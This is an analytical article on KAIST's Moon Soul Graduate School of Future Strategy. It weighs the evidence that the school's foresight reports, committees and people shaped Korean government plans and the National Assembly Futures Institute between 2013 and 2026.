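# The KAIST Moon Soul Graduate School of Future Strategy as policy adviser to the Korean government and National Assembly

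## The school and how outside advice reaches Korean policymakers

The Moon Soul Graduate School of Future Strategy is part of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), the state-funded science university in Daejeon, South Korea. It opened in 2013. Its professors teach foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. They also write long-term strategies for the country and take them to presidents, ministries and the National Assembly, Korea's single-chamber parliament. The motto on KAIST's *Mission & Vision* page, part of the school's English site, is "global think-tank".

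How the school's advice reaches policymakers is hard to establish, partly because so much of the public record comes from people who work at the school. For example, the school's early dates come from *National Foresight in Korea* (2019), a history of the field by two of its own researchers, Kyungmoo Heo and Yongseok Seo. *National Foresight in Korea* dates a "renaissance" of Korean futures studies from 2013 and lists the school's opening as the first entry under that heading. There is little reason to doubt the dates, but the description of the period as a "renaissance" would be more convincing from someone outside the school.

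### Origin, money and teaching

Kwang Hyung Lee, a KAIST professor of bio and brain engineering, founded the school of future strategy. In 2009 he had led the creation of KAIST's graduate schools of intellectual property and of science journalism, according to the Seoul business daily Asia Economy. The government approved the new school in 2012. It took master's students first, then doctoral students in 2015. Heo and Seo describe KAIST as the first academic institution in Korea to open a degree programme in futures studies. The school is named after Moon-Soul Chung, a businessman who made his fortune in semiconductor equipment and gave 20 million dollars in January 2014.

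National strategy is only part of the school's work. It offers master's degrees in future strategy, science journalism and intellectual property, as well as a doctorate. Half of the future strategy curriculum covers the theory and methods of futures studies, and the other half covers formal analytic tools for turning a strategy into a workable policy. The school also publishes a series of working papers, and a 2024 copy of the list, KAIST's *Working Paper*, has 72 entries. Their subjects include offshore wind strategy for countries that start late, the spread of public worry about generative AI, and the export of Korea's electronic customs system to Tanzania. Students must submit at least one draft paper before they sit the qualifying examination, so many of these papers are probably steps towards a degree, and it would be a mistake to count them as advice to government.

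The advice comes mostly from the school's professors and from its Research Center for Future Strategy, which also opened in 2013. Since 2014 the center has published a quarterly magazine, *See Futures*, and an annual report, *National Future Strategy*. Lee chaired the Future Preparation Committee, a group of outside experts at the science ministry. In 2016 he and others founded the Korea Association for Futures Studies, where the school's staff and students meet journalists, businesspeople and politicians.

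### Five years at a time

A Korean president serves one five-year term and cannot run again. Heo and Seo count this turnover among the main reasons why decades of foresight work added so little to the state's capacity to plan, and the history they tell supports this fairly well. In 1989 the president's office gained a Commission on the Twenty-First Century, whose members wrote scenarios for 2020. By 2008 it had become the Presidential Council for Future and Vision, which worked on climate change, resource depletion and ageing. The government that took office in 2013 set up a Committee for National Cohesion and created a Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning. The next government dropped "Future Planning" from the ministry's name in 2017. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state research body, opened a futures center in 1998 and closed it in 2018.

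Parliament did no better at first. Its members formed a special committee on future strategy in 2001, but the committee could not review or approve bills, and its membership changed too often for it to keep a consistent direction. Parliament later created the National Assembly Futures Institute (NAFI) by law, intending it to last longer, and opened it in May 2018.

A minister who likes an outside adviser's proposal may be gone in a year or two, and so may the office that received it. But every change of president also gives outside advisers a short period of opportunity, when the new team has to put together a programme quickly. The length of that period and who writes the programme depend on the kind of election.

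After a regular election, the winner waits about two months to take office while a transition committee drafts the new government's programme. If the presidency falls vacant, the constitution requires an election within 60 days and the winner starts work at once. That leaves no time for a transition committee, so a planning committee writes the programme while the new president is governing. Korea has had two presidential transitions of each kind since the school received its approval.

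| President | Election | Took office | Who drew up the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Geun-hye | 19 December 2012, regular | 25 February 2013 | Transition committee |
| Moon Jae-in | 9 May 2017, early, after Park's removal | 10 May 2017 | Planning committee, with the president in office |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | 9 March 2022, regular | 10 May 2022 | Transition committee |
| Lee Jae Myung | 3 June 2025, early, after Yoon's removal | 4 June 2025 | Planning committee, with the president in office |

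Park's transition came too early for the research center, which published nothing until 2014. The school could have offered its strategies during the three transitions since then, but two of them, in May 2017 and June 2025, lacked the usual two months. To be useful in those two, an adviser needed to have a finished text ready. An annual report of national strategies suits that situation fairly well, though having a text ready is not evidence that anybody on the committee opened it.

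### Ways in

Publishing is the simplest route. The school decides what goes into its annual report and when it appears. Any official can read the report, though officials are also free to ignore it.

Speaking in public works in much the same way, with the advantage that the audience is in the room. Asia Economy's *Seo Yong-seok "Science has no borders, but technology does"* reports that in April 2025 Seo told a breakfast seminar of the Anmin Policy Forum in Seoul that Korea should set up a "Global Talent Agency" to recruit able people from abroad, with the Singapore government as the model. The proposal is clear, dated and attributed to Seo, so it is easy to follow up. The school's own advice is harder to identify at other events. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), the state body that runs the national science and technology foresight survey, announced a forum on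 Korea in 2050 for 21 May 2026, with the school as its partner. According to the programme in Asia Economy's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*, a KISTEP director would present the survey's first results and five experts from other institutions would propose strategies on security, AI, population, climate and social trust. The forum gave the school a hearing among people who draft science policy, but Seo's role was to chair the panel discussion rather than propose a strategy.

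A seat on an official committee brings an adviser much closer to the decision. In 2024 the government adopted its first basic plan for national strategic technologies, a five-year plan that the law requires, and Seo wrote in Asia Economy that he had co-chaired the advisory committee for it. But civil servants and other experts also work on such a plan, so his role as co-chair does not show which parts he proposed or whether he argued against some of them.

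Commissioned research raises a different problem. A ministry that pays for a study will probably read it, but it has also chosen the question and may have a fair idea of the answer it wants. If the ministry's next plan resembles the study, the ministry may have influenced the researchers rather than the reverse. Heo and Seo see a similar trade-off in foresight units inside government. Such units can easily align their findings with the policy agenda, which narrows their long-term view to what the current administration hopes to achieve.

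Finally, the school runs courses for officials. Its English site lists an Advanced National Future Strategy Program and a Future Strategy Sejong Academy (Sejong is the planned city south of Seoul where most ministries have their offices). The Korean menu lists a senior course in national future strategy, others in intellectual property and global public procurement, and teaching that government bodies and companies commission. The school also recruits degree students with Sejong in mind. The notices it posted at KAIST for spring 2026 entry include material from an admissions briefing labelled "Sejong".

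A civil servant who spends a term on such a course may well bring a way of thinking back to the ministry, but that influence is nearly impossible to trace, partly because other schools offer similar courses. Seoul National University runs a national policy course for public and private leaders. According to its prospectus, *제103기 국가정책과정* (2026), the United Nations Development Programme and the Korean government helped set up the course in 1971. The university was recruiting the 103rd class while the 102nd was in session. KAIST's business college also has a course, in public innovation and digital government. In the brochure for the 49th class, *공공혁신·eGovernance고위과정* (2026), KAIST promises to act as a think tank for government reform. A "KAIST course for officials" in a news report may therefore have nothing to do with the Moon Soul school.

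### Who is speaking

The same confusion runs through most coverage of KAIST's policy work, because "KAIST" in a headline can stand for at least four speakers.

The school is one source of advice and the president of KAIST is another. These two overlap the most, because the school's founder, Lee, was president for more than five years. KAIST's board elected him on 18 February 2021, as Kim reported in *'Eccentric Professor' in Drama Becomes Next KAIST President (Summary)*. Choongsik Bae, a mechanical engineer, succeeded him on 1 July 2026, according to 정 (2026), *'Beyond' 내세운 배충식 KAIST 총장 "혁신 넘어 새로운 기준 만드는 대학으로"*. As president, Lee usually spoke for the whole university, which had laboratories to fund. In September 2024 the National Assembly's science committee invited him to lecture, and he urged its members to back AI semiconductors, stem cells and gene editing, and climate and energy technology.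 Afterwards he told reporters that the law governing KAIST should make future strategy part of the university's mission, and a Democratic Party member, Cha Ji-ho, proposed an amendment to that effect. Asia Economy's report of that day, *The Eccentric President's Proposal*, mentions the school only as something Lee had helped to found. The lecture and the amendment therefore belong to KAIST's record rather than the school's, unless it turns out that the school's staff drafted them.

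KAIST also has a policy institute for national strategic technologies (the strategic technology institute). Seo directed it in 2024 while he was a professor at the school, so readers of that year's news have to check which title he was using. The two bodies are separate. In the list of KAIST appointments in 박 (2026), in *[인사] KAIST*, published in July 2026, the institute has its own entry and a new director, Choi Han-lim. The programme for the KISTEP forum also listed Seo under the school and another researcher, Cho Sanggeun, under the institute.

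The Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy is the easiest of the four to overlook. Its name and subject are close to those of the Moon Soul school, and KAIST places both in the same college, but as separate units.

Professors who hold several posts also make it harder to tell which body is giving advice. Jae-Suk Yang, a professor at the school, lists on his own page, *Jae-Suk YANG*, adjunct posts in four other parts of KAIST, including data science and security, and the deputy directorship of a Future Government Leadership Center. If he advised a ministry, he could be representing any of these six bodies. It makes sense to credit the school when its professors speak or publish under its name, and otherwise to name the body they were representing.

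### A test for uptake

"Influence" is a vague term that advisers tend to apply freely to their own work. "Uptake" is narrower and means that a proposal has been adopted in a law, budget, plan or institution, with evidence connecting the adoption to the adviser. Establishing uptake requires answering four questions.

1. Did the school deliver the proposal to somebody who could act on it, or at least publish it where they would see it?
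2. Did officials or politicians respond, for instance with a meeting, a written reply or a question in committee?
3. Did the government or parliament adopt a measure that matches the proposal in substance?
4. Does any document link the measure to the proposal?

Good evidence on the last point would be a citation in a government plan, committee minutes, a contract, or a statement from the official who made the decision. An adviser's own recollection is weaker evidence, because advisers tend to remember the meetings that went well.

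The test is strict and will miss some influence, since a conversation over dinner can change a minister's mind without leaving a document. Where no document turns up, nobody has shown that policymakers used the advice, but it may still have had an effect. A looser test would be worse, because similar policy proposals in Korea tend to come from many sources at once.

In a hypothetical case, the school publishes a report in October calling for a state training account for every worker over fifty. An aide to a presidential candidate comes to the launch and asks for copies. The candidate wins, and by the following summer the new government's programme includes a training account for workers over fifty. This looks like a success for the school, which might report it as one in its newsletter.

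But the government would very likely have adopted the account without the school if a state labour institute had recommended it two years earlier, the unions had campaigned for it, and both large parties had included it in their manifestos. Even then, if the school's report had proposed 37 days of paid training leave for each worker, a figure found in no other proposal, and the government's programme had used the same figure, that would be real evidence of the school's influence. It would be indirect evidence, since a number can reach a committee through several people. Minutes in which a member of the planning committee cites the report would be stronger evidence.

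## National strategy reports and work for ministries, 2013 to 2017

One of the school's earliest attempts to advise the government was a series of public talks. On 7 February 2014, its research center and the Korean Federation of Science and Technology Societies opened a forum on planning for 2025 at the Press Center in central Seoul. Song (2014), writing for the JoongAng newspaper group in *Forum dedicated to creative ideas begins*, reported that the forum would meet on the first Friday of each month until November and that experts would pitch ideas that could help the government form its strategies.

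Lee O-young, a novelist and Korea's first minister of culture, spoke first. He said Koreans had put their effort into devices and neglected what people do with them. Korea had a music download service, Soribada, and the technology to make MP3 players, but nobody there had connected the two, as Steve Jobs did with the iPod. Lee O-young also accused the government of blindly believing that information technology would produce a "creative economy". This was fairly blunt for a forum meant to help the government, but it was advice about attitudes, which a ministry could not have put into a plan or a budget. He also advised the JoongAng Ilbo, which may help explain why Song's story covers his speech at length but not the discussion that followed.

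### The annual report and the magazine

The school later moved to weekly meetings. Seol and Suh (2016), in *Entrepreneur in Academic Research*, interviewed the school's founder, Kwang Hyung Lee, in December 2016. They reported that the school had held a Conference on Strategies for National Development every Friday for about two years, or around 90 sessions, and had published the results as the book *National Future Strategy*. Their account is friendly, as Suh had known Lee since Lee's student days in France, but the number of sessions is plausible. In 2017 a speaker presented a paper at KAIST's 128th national future strategy seminar, apparently part of the same series.

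By the end of 2016 the book had reached its third edition. Each edition carried the following year in its title, so the first, for 2015, appeared in 2014. The weekly conference had barely begun by then, and the first edition probably drew more on the monthly forum.

The third edition, *Korean National Future Strategy 2017*, shows why it is hard to tell whether the government used these reports. Its topics came from the Friday sessions. Seol and Suh list the school as the author, so it is unclear whether a professor, a student or a visiting speaker drafted a given chapter. They do not describe any of the book's proposals or mention an office that received it. The school released it through a publisher in Paju, near Seoul, for general sale, so it was not addressed to anyone in particular. Officials may still have come across it, since the school was running its national strategy course in Sejong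 twice a year. The book also came out about five months before the early election of May 2017.

The quarterly magazine had a narrower audience. KAIST's *See Futures* (2017), on the school's site, describes it as a place for futures and strategy researchers to exchange information and recent results. The site lists 15 issues, one for every season from winter 2013 to summer 2017. Heo and Seo give a slightly later start, 2014. Visitors have downloaded each issue about 1,300 to 3,000 times, but the school dates every entry 29 April 2021, so the downloads probably reflect later readers and are little evidence of who read the magazine when it was new.

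### The Future Preparation Committee

Kwang Hyung Lee, while head of the school, had a much more direct route to the government as chair of the Future Preparation Committee, which the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning set up in 2014 with 17 members. According to Heo and Seo, the committee's task was to identify issues that could bring opportunities or threats in politics, society, the economy, science and technology, and the environment.

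Despite Lee's position, the state institute KISTEP managed the committee's foresight work, and his school took part as a partner. Yoo and Ahn (2017) describe this division of labour in *Comparison on technology foresight studies by Korea government*. Both worked at KISTEP, so they were well placed to know, but they also had some reason to put their own institute first. However, they criticised the committee's reports quite sharply, so they were not protecting the institute.

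The committee published five reports between 2015 and 2017 in a series titled "Korea in ten years". Earlier exercises of this kind had each produced a single government publication, but the committee published its reports as books for general readers. It looked only ten years ahead and addressed a few policy problems instead of setting out an overall vision of the country.

| Year | Subject | Main content |
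|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future issues | 28 issues and 15 core technologies, with an analysis of the links among them |
| 2016 | Quality of life | Seven directions for social change and nine technology-based responses in health, culture and convenience, and the environment |
| 2016 | Growth | Four strategies for growth that also creates jobs, with ten promising services as examples |
| 2017 | Jobs | Eleven human competencies and reforms in four areas |
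| 2017 | Production and consumption | New business models, more capacity to innovate, better rules and infrastructure, and a new culture and ethics |

The 2015 report set the agenda for the other four. The committee began with horizon scanning, a broad search for early signs of change, which produced the list of issues and technologies. It then assessed their importance, likelihood and impact, and used network analysis to study how they were connected. In this kind of analysis, an issue with many connections can rank highly even if few people would name it as the most important.

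A lifestyle that values quality of life had the strongest links to the 28 issues, and a "manufacturing revolution" had the strongest links to the 15 technologies. The committee wrote one report on quality of life and one on growth for the first issue, and one on jobs and one on production and consumption for the second.

Choosing issues by their connections is attractive because a policy on a well-connected issue may help with several others, but it also favours broadly defined issues. Almost everything a government does affects quality of life, for example. A narrow problem, such as where to store spent nuclear fuel, would have few links however urgent it was.

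### The jobs report and the ministry's response

In the jobs report, the committee identified 11 competencies that people would need once intelligent machines had spread through the economy. It sorted them into three groups: seeing problems in ways that others do not, combining different values into new solutions, and communicating in order to cooperate. Across the series, the committee used literature reviews, workshops, surveys and interviews, in a different mix for each subject.

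The committee then recommended changes to national institutions so that people with these abilities could do well. It said that schools should fit education to the individual, and that the country needed a wider range of occupations and a different corporate culture. It also said the government should improve the social safety net and the conditions for creating good jobs.

It is hard to disagree with any of this, which makes its effect hard to trace. Almost any Korean government could claim to be improving the safety net, with or without the committee's advice. The growth report was more specific and named ten services that the committee thought could expand even in a weak economy. The committee announced them publicly, and the French-Korean chamber of commerce (FKCCI) told its members about them in *10 futuristic services in era of low growth*. No ministry budget line has come to light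 that cites the report and funds one of those services.

The Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning helped circulate the reports. The English edition of its jobs report, *Finding a Path to Future Jobs* (2017), went online in December 2017 with the ministry, by then renamed, as its source. The credits list the committee, KISTEP and "KAIST", but a foreign reader could not tell that "KAIST" meant the Moon Soul school.

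Yoo and Ahn give no example of a recommendation that the ministry carried out. They conclude that foresight reports on science and technology had become less likely to lead to action than those of earlier decades. They propose giving foresight a firmer place in the system, and their model is the preliminary feasibility study, in which the budget authorities estimate the long-term effects of a large research project before committing money to it. Ahn had written several articles about these studies, which may explain the choice. However, the studies are directly connected to a spending decision, and the committee's work was not.

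The change of government made action even less likely. The committee published its last two reports in 2017, still under the ministry's old name, so officials who read the recommendations on jobs either had a new minister or were about to get one. Heo and Seo list no committee reports after 2017, and they do not say whether the government dissolved the committee or stopped convening it. The ministry, by then called the Ministry of Science and ICT, returned to long-range strategy in October 2020 with different partners. The cover of its *Innovate Korea 2045* (2020) credits the ministry, the Science and Technology Policy Institute and KAIST.

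### Student designs for government, and an award

Some of the school's students were working on how to make a government act on long-term advice, the problem that had troubled the committee. In February 2017 one of them completed a 48-page master's thesis on a draft law for managing the nation's future and coordinating medium- and long-term policy. Its keywords include receptiveness to futures research, integrated administration and cooperative work, which suggests the student argued that officials would pay more attention to foresight if the law made ministries coordinate their plans.

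S. Cho's master's thesis of the same year dealt with alternative ways of organising the government to produce a national strategy. Heo and Seo cite it only for the history of the school's research center.

The theses are better evidence of the school's teaching than of its influence on parliament. There is no public sign that a member of the National Assembly turned either design into a bill. The bill for the National Assembly Futures Institute cannot have come from the theses, because members proposed it in 2014, three years before the students finished.

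The school has also tried to influence policy through its Future Generation Award, given since 2015, which KAIST describes as the first of its kind in the world. The school defines the future generation as people not yet born, together with minors who cannot influence policy or legislation but have to live with the results. The award is meant for individuals and organisations that have studied present systems, policies and strategies and proposed alternatives that would make future generations happier. The president of KAIST issues the plaque.

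A committee of experts scores the candidates. It can give up to 30 points each for research, social contribution and activities on behalf of future generations, and another 20 for achievements that the committee itself recognises. These add up to 110, although the printed total is 100. A legislator or civil servant who has worked on long-term policy could presumably qualify. KAIST's description lists no winners, so it does not show whether the school has ever used the award to build ties with parliament or a ministry.

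### Experts and citizens

Heo and Seo argue that Korean foresight has mostly served government planning. In the 1970s, they write, futures studies in Korea meant working towards a single desired future of rapid growth, modelled on the United States and Japan, with little room to study alternatives. Later governments widened the subject matter, but officials and small groups of experts still set the agenda. Ordinary citizens, whom Heo and Seo call the major "customer" of government policy, had no regular way to take part.

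Yoo and Ahn came to a similar view by comparing the committee's series with two earlier government exercises, a 1971 study of Korea in the year 2000 and a 2010 science and technology vision for 2040. They classified all three using a scheme that divides technology foresight into five generations. In the first generation, experts try to predict which fields of science will succeed. Later generations involve companies, officials and social groups, and give more attention to social problems.

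Yoo and Ahn placed the committee's series in the fifth generation for its goals, because it looked at broad economic and social questions, but in the first generation for participation, alongside the 1971 study. The 1971 study had involved 1,060 people and the 2010 exercise had surveyed 1,111 scientists and engineers, but experts had led both, and Yoo and Ahn did not count a large survey as a change in who was in charge. The committee did more than its predecessors to survey the general public and to write for it. In Yoo and Ahn's judgement, however, the experts still worked out the strategy and then explained it to everyone else, a habit left over from the years when Korea was poor.

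Much of this applies to the school's own reports. The 2014 forum was a platform for experts, and Seol and Suh mention no role for citizens in the Friday conference or the book that came out of it. The Korea Association for Futures Studies, which the school supports, holds events open to anyone. Heo and Seo present these as a way to encourage participation, but they give no example of a strategy that changed because of something said at one. They also set a higher standard, under which citizens should have several futures to choose from, a reason to expect that policy will follow their choice, and a chance to see their lives change as a result. The school could offer the choice in an annual book, but it could not guarantee the other two.

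The charge of serving government planning applies less well to the school, because Moon-Soul Chung's gift meant it did not need a ministry to commission the annual report. But the school was hardly detached from government, since its head chaired a ministry's committee and its forum was meant to help the government.

There is a reasonable case for leaving much of this work to experts, because a yearly deadline allows little time for consulting the public and most people have no basis for judging which technologies will be ready in ten years. But experts know no better than anyone else what makes a life good, so the case is much weaker for quality of life, which the committee found to be the most connected issue of all.

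## The National Assembly Futures Institute and the school's part in it

Heo and Seo hoped that parliament, through the National Assembly Futures Institute (NAFI), would bring citizens into foresight, which the ministries had failed to do. NAFI opened in May 2018, a few months before their history of Korean foresight appeared online. Both of them worked at the school, but the evidence that the school helped to create NAFI is weak, partly because parliament was studying the idea before the school existed.

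### From a special committee to a law

The special committee of 2001 was parliament's first cross-party body for long-term questions. It had no say over bills, so it could do little more than complain about a ministry's long-term plan.

In 2010 the National Assembly Research Service, which does policy research for members, published a study by D. Kim, Y. Seo and Y. Song on how to use the results of futures research in policy. Heo and Seo write that the first feasibility study of a futures institute inside the legislature dates from the same year, and they very probably mean this study.

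Y. Seo is probably Yongseok Seo, who later became a professor at the school. The Korea Institute of Public Administration, a state research body, published three other reports by a Y. Seo in 2010, 2015 and 2016, so he most likely worked there. The first was about an alternative national futures institute. Heo and Seo rely heavily on these reports, as authors tend to do with their own earlier work. If this is the same man, a future member of the school helped make the case for NAFI three years before the school opened.

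Assembly members proposed the National Assembly Futures Institute Act in 2014, under President Park Geun-hye, and the Assembly passed it under Moon Jae-in. According to 양 in the legal news site LawFact, the vote took place in November 2017 and the institute was due to open on 28 May 2018. The Assembly funds the institute, whose task is to predict and analyse changes in the country's circumstances and draw up medium- and long-term strategies for national development.

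Neither the institute's first president nor its first auditor came from the Moon Soul school. Chung Sye-kyun, then Speaker of the Assembly, appointed Park Jin as president after the Assembly's steering committee approved the choice. Park was an economist at the KDI School of Public Policy and Management, which belongs to the state-funded Korea Development Institute. The auditor, Kim Jun-ki, was a professor at Seoul National University who had run the Assembly's budget office until 2017.

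### The argument for putting foresight in parliament

Heo and Seo argue for an institute in parliament mostly by criticising the alternatives. Besides the short horizons of ministries and presidents, they complain of "ministry selfishness", by which they seem to mean that each ministry puts its own interests first. They argue that such an institute would be free of these pressures and would help the Assembly to check the government's policies.

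Heo and Seo also saw a democratic advantage. Because the Assembly represents the public, its institute could bring citizens' opinions into long-term planning and give politicians, officials and researchers a place to discuss it. They wanted NAFI to teach citizens how to think about the future and to connect Korea's scattered foresight organisations, and they proposed a foresight unit in each local community.

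They concede that party bargaining could taint the institute's work, and that parliament is badly placed to turn research into policy. The second point is awkward for them because they also say NAFI exists to bridge the gap between futures research and its implementation. The Assembly has some power over policy because it votes on laws and budgets. But ministries carry them out, and a committee can rarely tell from a report about life in 2050 which budget line to change next year.

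The independence they describe is also less complete than it sounds. The Speaker directly supervises NAFI, according to *National Assembly Futures Institute (NAFI)*, a profile by EPTA, a mainly European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. Speakers serve for two years, less than half a president's term, and the parties on the steering committee have a say in who runs the institute. NAFI's main protection is that it has its own law. A new Speaker who found it useless would need the Assembly to repeal that law, whereas the Science and Technology Policy Institute faced no such obstacle when it closed its own futures center in 2018. The law is a good reason to expect that NAFI will survive, but not that anyone will act on its reports.

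Heo and Seo draw most of this argument from earlier work. They take the idea of a route for public opinion from the 2010 study for the Assembly's research service, and the weaknesses from a 2011 article by D. Kim and J. Jung. They cite Y. Seo's 2015 report for the requirement that the institute be permanent and politically neutral. Their paper went online in October 2018, eleven months after the Assembly passed the Act, so it cannot have influenced the vote.

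### The school's known ties to NAFI

The firmest tie between the school and NAFI is a working paper that Heo and Seo wrote for the school in 2018. It uses NAFI as a case to examine how to judge whether a new futures institute is ready to operate. Their published history cites the paper for the qualities that supporters had wanted in such an institute since 2010, including permanence, neutrality and public participation. The school therefore studied NAFI from the start, but there is no sign that the Assembly commissioned the paper or changed its preparations because of it.

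Heo and Seo also had some stake in NAFI's success. Heo was a doctoral candidate at the school, and Seo was responsible for its graduate programme in future strategy. A new institute that hired foresight researchers would be an obvious employer for the school's students, and perhaps for Heo himself. Their argument may still be right, but their stake is a reason to look for other supporters before concluding that the case for NAFI was strong.

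No public source connects Kwang Hyung Lee, the school's founder, with the drafting of the Act or with NAFI's governance. As chair of the Future Preparation Committee, he was leading the kind of government-run foresight that NAFI was meant to correct, though he may still have supported the bill. The Korea Association for Futures Studies, where the school's staff could meet politicians, started two years after the bill, too late for them to have proposed it there.

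There may be a personal link through Park Jin. 양's summary of his career lists him as a visiting fellow at the Korea Institute of Public Administration from December 2015 to May 2016. If Yongseok Seo was working there at the time, the two could easily have discussed the institute that Park would later run. But this would have been a conversation between colleagues at a state research body, and there would be little reason to credit it to the KAIST school in Daejeon, which neither of them worked for.

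Graduates of the school may well work at NAFI, but it is unclear which of them do, if any, and news outlets would be unlikely to report the appointment of a junior researcher.

No formal agreement between the school and NAFI has come to light, nor has a joint event or a study that one commissioned from the other. Smaller forms of cooperation are harder to notice and may have gone unreported. The school does sign formal agreements with other public bodies. Choi reported in *Gyeongbuk Province, KAIST & POSTECH Sign MOU for 'Future Strategy Establishment'* that in 2021 the school and the future strategy planning group of North Gyeongsang Province agreed to lasting exchange and joint projects. The provincial governor and Lee, by then president of KAIST, attended the signing.

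The Millennium Project, an international futures network with a branch in Korea, describes a visit to the Assembly when NAFI was a year old. Youngsook Park, who chairs the Korean branch, and a colleague from the network met NAFI's director and his staff, then held a session for other Assembly employees. One visit is not much of a relationship, but the public record contains no similar meeting between NAFI and the school.

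### Who can take the credit

The school's researchers supported the Act that established NAFI, but their known writings on it for the school date from 2018, after the Act passed, and no document connects the Act to anything the school had published earlier. Their support is better described as agreement with a decision parliament had already made, so NAFI does not count as a success for the school under the test of uptake.

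The Assembly's research service, which published the 2010 study, has a much stronger claim to credit, as do the members who proposed the bill and saw it through. The three researchers who wrote the study deserve credit too. Yongseok Seo may be one of them, in which case he has a better claim than the school, where he now works. He could then truthfully say that he had argued for a national futures institute years before Korea had one, which could mislead listeners into thinking that the school had argued for it as well.

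The school may have contributed in undocumented ways. It was training foresight researchers while the bill was before parliament, which might have reassured legislators who doubted that Korea had enough specialists to staff an institute. This is speculation, and the Korea Development Institute and several other state bodies also had futures researchers.

### NAFI at work

Slides by the National Assembly of the Republic of Korea (2023) help explain why members might want such an institute. Over five terms of the Assembly, the number of bills that members submitted rose from 1,144 to 16,734. With that many bills to read, members have little time to study questions about the 2040s. The slides place futures research beside the work of the research service and the budget office, and distinguish longer-term visions from immediate issues. The research fields include the economy, quality of life,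 big data, unification with the North, democracy, and climate and energy.

The institute has since published on many of these. *브리프형 심층분석 보고서*, an anonymous compilation from 국회미래연구원 (the institute's Korean name), covers several series of NAFI briefs from January to early October 2022. One series, "National Future Strategy Insight", had reached its 53rd issue, and its subjects that year included pensions in an ageing population, conflicts over the closure of coal power stations, and the happiness of people who live alone. Its title is easily confused with that of the school's annual report, *National Future Strategy*. The phrase is common in Korean policy writing, so the similarity is not evidence that the institute and the school worked together.

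Heo and Seo published their recommendations for NAFI when the institute was five months old and its practices were still taking shape, so the school may have had influence here too. They advised NAFI to build networks with foresight organisations abroad, and in October 2019 it became an associate member of EPTA. The advice may have contributed to this, but Park Jin had presented NAFI to foresight specialists in Washington in July 2018, before the advice appeared, and a new parliamentary institute would probably have looked for foreign partners anyway.

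Their main recommendation was public participation, but NAFI seems to have taken a different approach in at least one large project. *Priority setting for 2050 future images and policy agendas* (Heo, Lee and Min, 2023), a study funded by NAFI, describes a method for involving the National Assembly in choosing a vision of Korea in 2050 and the policies to go with it. The first author is J. Heo, but the surname is too common to suggest a link with Kyungmoo Heo of the school. Heo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the Assembly represents the people and contains several parties. This is a sensible answer to party bargaining, because a vision that members of rival parties helped to choose is more likely to last. But it involves citizens only through the politicians they elected, whereas Heo and Seo had wanted people to choose among several futures for themselves.

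They also wanted foresight to spread to local government, with NAFI's help if possible. The school, rather than NAFI, took a small step in that direction with its 2021 agreement with North Gyeongsang Province.

### Parliament's other long-term planners

NAFI has never been the only public body working on the country's long-term future. By 2022 the Assembly also had a National Medium to Long-Term Agenda Committee, which identified the country's long-term challenges under the title Vision 2037. The finance ministry has a committee with a similar name, which in 2018 was preparing a plan called Vision 2050. In slides on the Assembly's information services, Anna Lee traces a National Strategy Information Center, which opened in August 2022, and an online portal, which followed in February 2023, back to the parliamentary committee.

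This connects long-term planning to an institution more clearly than anything in the school's own record. Lee does not name the committee's members, so it is unclear whether anyone from the school sat on it. If someone did, the school could claim some credit for the result, but only a little without minutes or a draft showing who proposed the center.

The portal collects material on national security, future development and current policy, from food supply to energy. Lee's plans for expanding its network give figures of 6,800 in Korea and 70 abroad, so the school could well be part of it without having any special standing. In 2026 the National Assembly Library was still adding documents, from a United Nations survey of digital government to a brief on areas with too few doctors, and sorting them by standing committee. These committees examine bills, so the portal at least puts long-term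 research in front of the members who do that work.

On 16 November 2026 Cho Jeong-sik, who supervises NAFI as the current Speaker, set up an advisory committee under his own office to prepare a constitutional revision, which he hopes to achieve in 2027. 최 and 정 (2026) report in *조정식 “헌법개정자문위 공동위원장에 김형오·정세균 임명”* that he called it a design for the nation's future. One of the committee's two chairs is Chung Sye-kyun, who appointed NAFI's first president.

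Parliament has considered revising the constitution before. Chung started a special committee on the constitution as Speaker in 2017, and his co-chair, Kim Hyong-o, created an advisory committee in 2008, yet the text has not changed since 1987. That record casts doubt on the continuity that Heo and Seo expected from parliament. The revision could also affect their argument more directly. Cho has ruled out a further term for the sitting president, but if a new constitution allowed later presidents two consecutive terms, some of them would have time to carry out a long-term plan themselves.

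## Advice to three governments, 2017 to 2026

### Three changes of president

It is unclear whether anyone at the school gave its annual report to Moon Jae-in's team around the May 2017 election. There is no known submission from the school to his campaign or to the planning committee that wrote his programme.

Other parts of KAIST were more visible during the campaigns. KAIST held a "Science Policy Dialogue with Presidential Campaigns" before the 2017 vote, according to Kim's *KAIST to Verify Science and Technology Policies of Major Presidential Candidates*. Before the March 2022 election, its separate Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy invited the candidates and their officials to three days of debates with young scientists and engineers. In January 2022, a column in Asia Economy criticised the main parties' candidates for staying away from a science debate run by KAIST and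 other scientific organisations, or sending substitutes.

The white paper by Yoon Suk Yeol's transition committee, available on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, includes photographs of an April 2022 visit to a nanotechnology centre attached to KAIST, but the visit was unrelated to future strategy. No published account names a professor of the school as a member of this committee or of the planning committees of 2017 and 2025. All three had many members and advisers, so a name-by-name search might still find one.

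Kwang Hyung Lee, the school's founder, advised both Moon's and Yoon's governments, but as president of KAIST and mostly on intellectual property. In April 2021 the patent office made him head of a task force to prepare a plan against unfair competition and the theft of trade secrets. The office then adopted a five-year plan on that subject. Its commissioner connected the plan to Lee in comments to Asia Economy, but did not say which parts came from him. Under Yoon, Lee became civilian co-chair of the presidential committee on intellectual property for two years from August 2024, alongside the prime minister. *Kwanghyung Lee, KAIST President, Appointed as New Private Chairman*, in Asia Economy's English edition, The Asia Business Daily, lists several earlier posts in the same field, none of them held in the school's name.

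The school's closest known tie to President Lee Jae Myung's government is Cha Ji-ho, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly and a doctor by training. A profile by AMCHAM Korea, the American chamber of commerce, describes him as an associate professor at the Moon Soul school and chair of his party's special committee on AI future strategy. The profile gives no dates for the professorship, so he may have stopped teaching when he entered the Assembly.

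Cha worked on a policy called the "AI Basic Society" during the martial law crisis that began in December 2024, and he told Asia Economy that the new president had since put it on the state agenda. In April 2026 the president gave him a plaque for helping design the policy (*President Lee Presents Plaque of Appreciation to Jiho Cha*, The Asia Business Daily). The office that adopts a policy rarely names its designer. But Cha was acting as a legislator and party official, and nobody has shown that he drew on the school's research, so the school can't share the credit.

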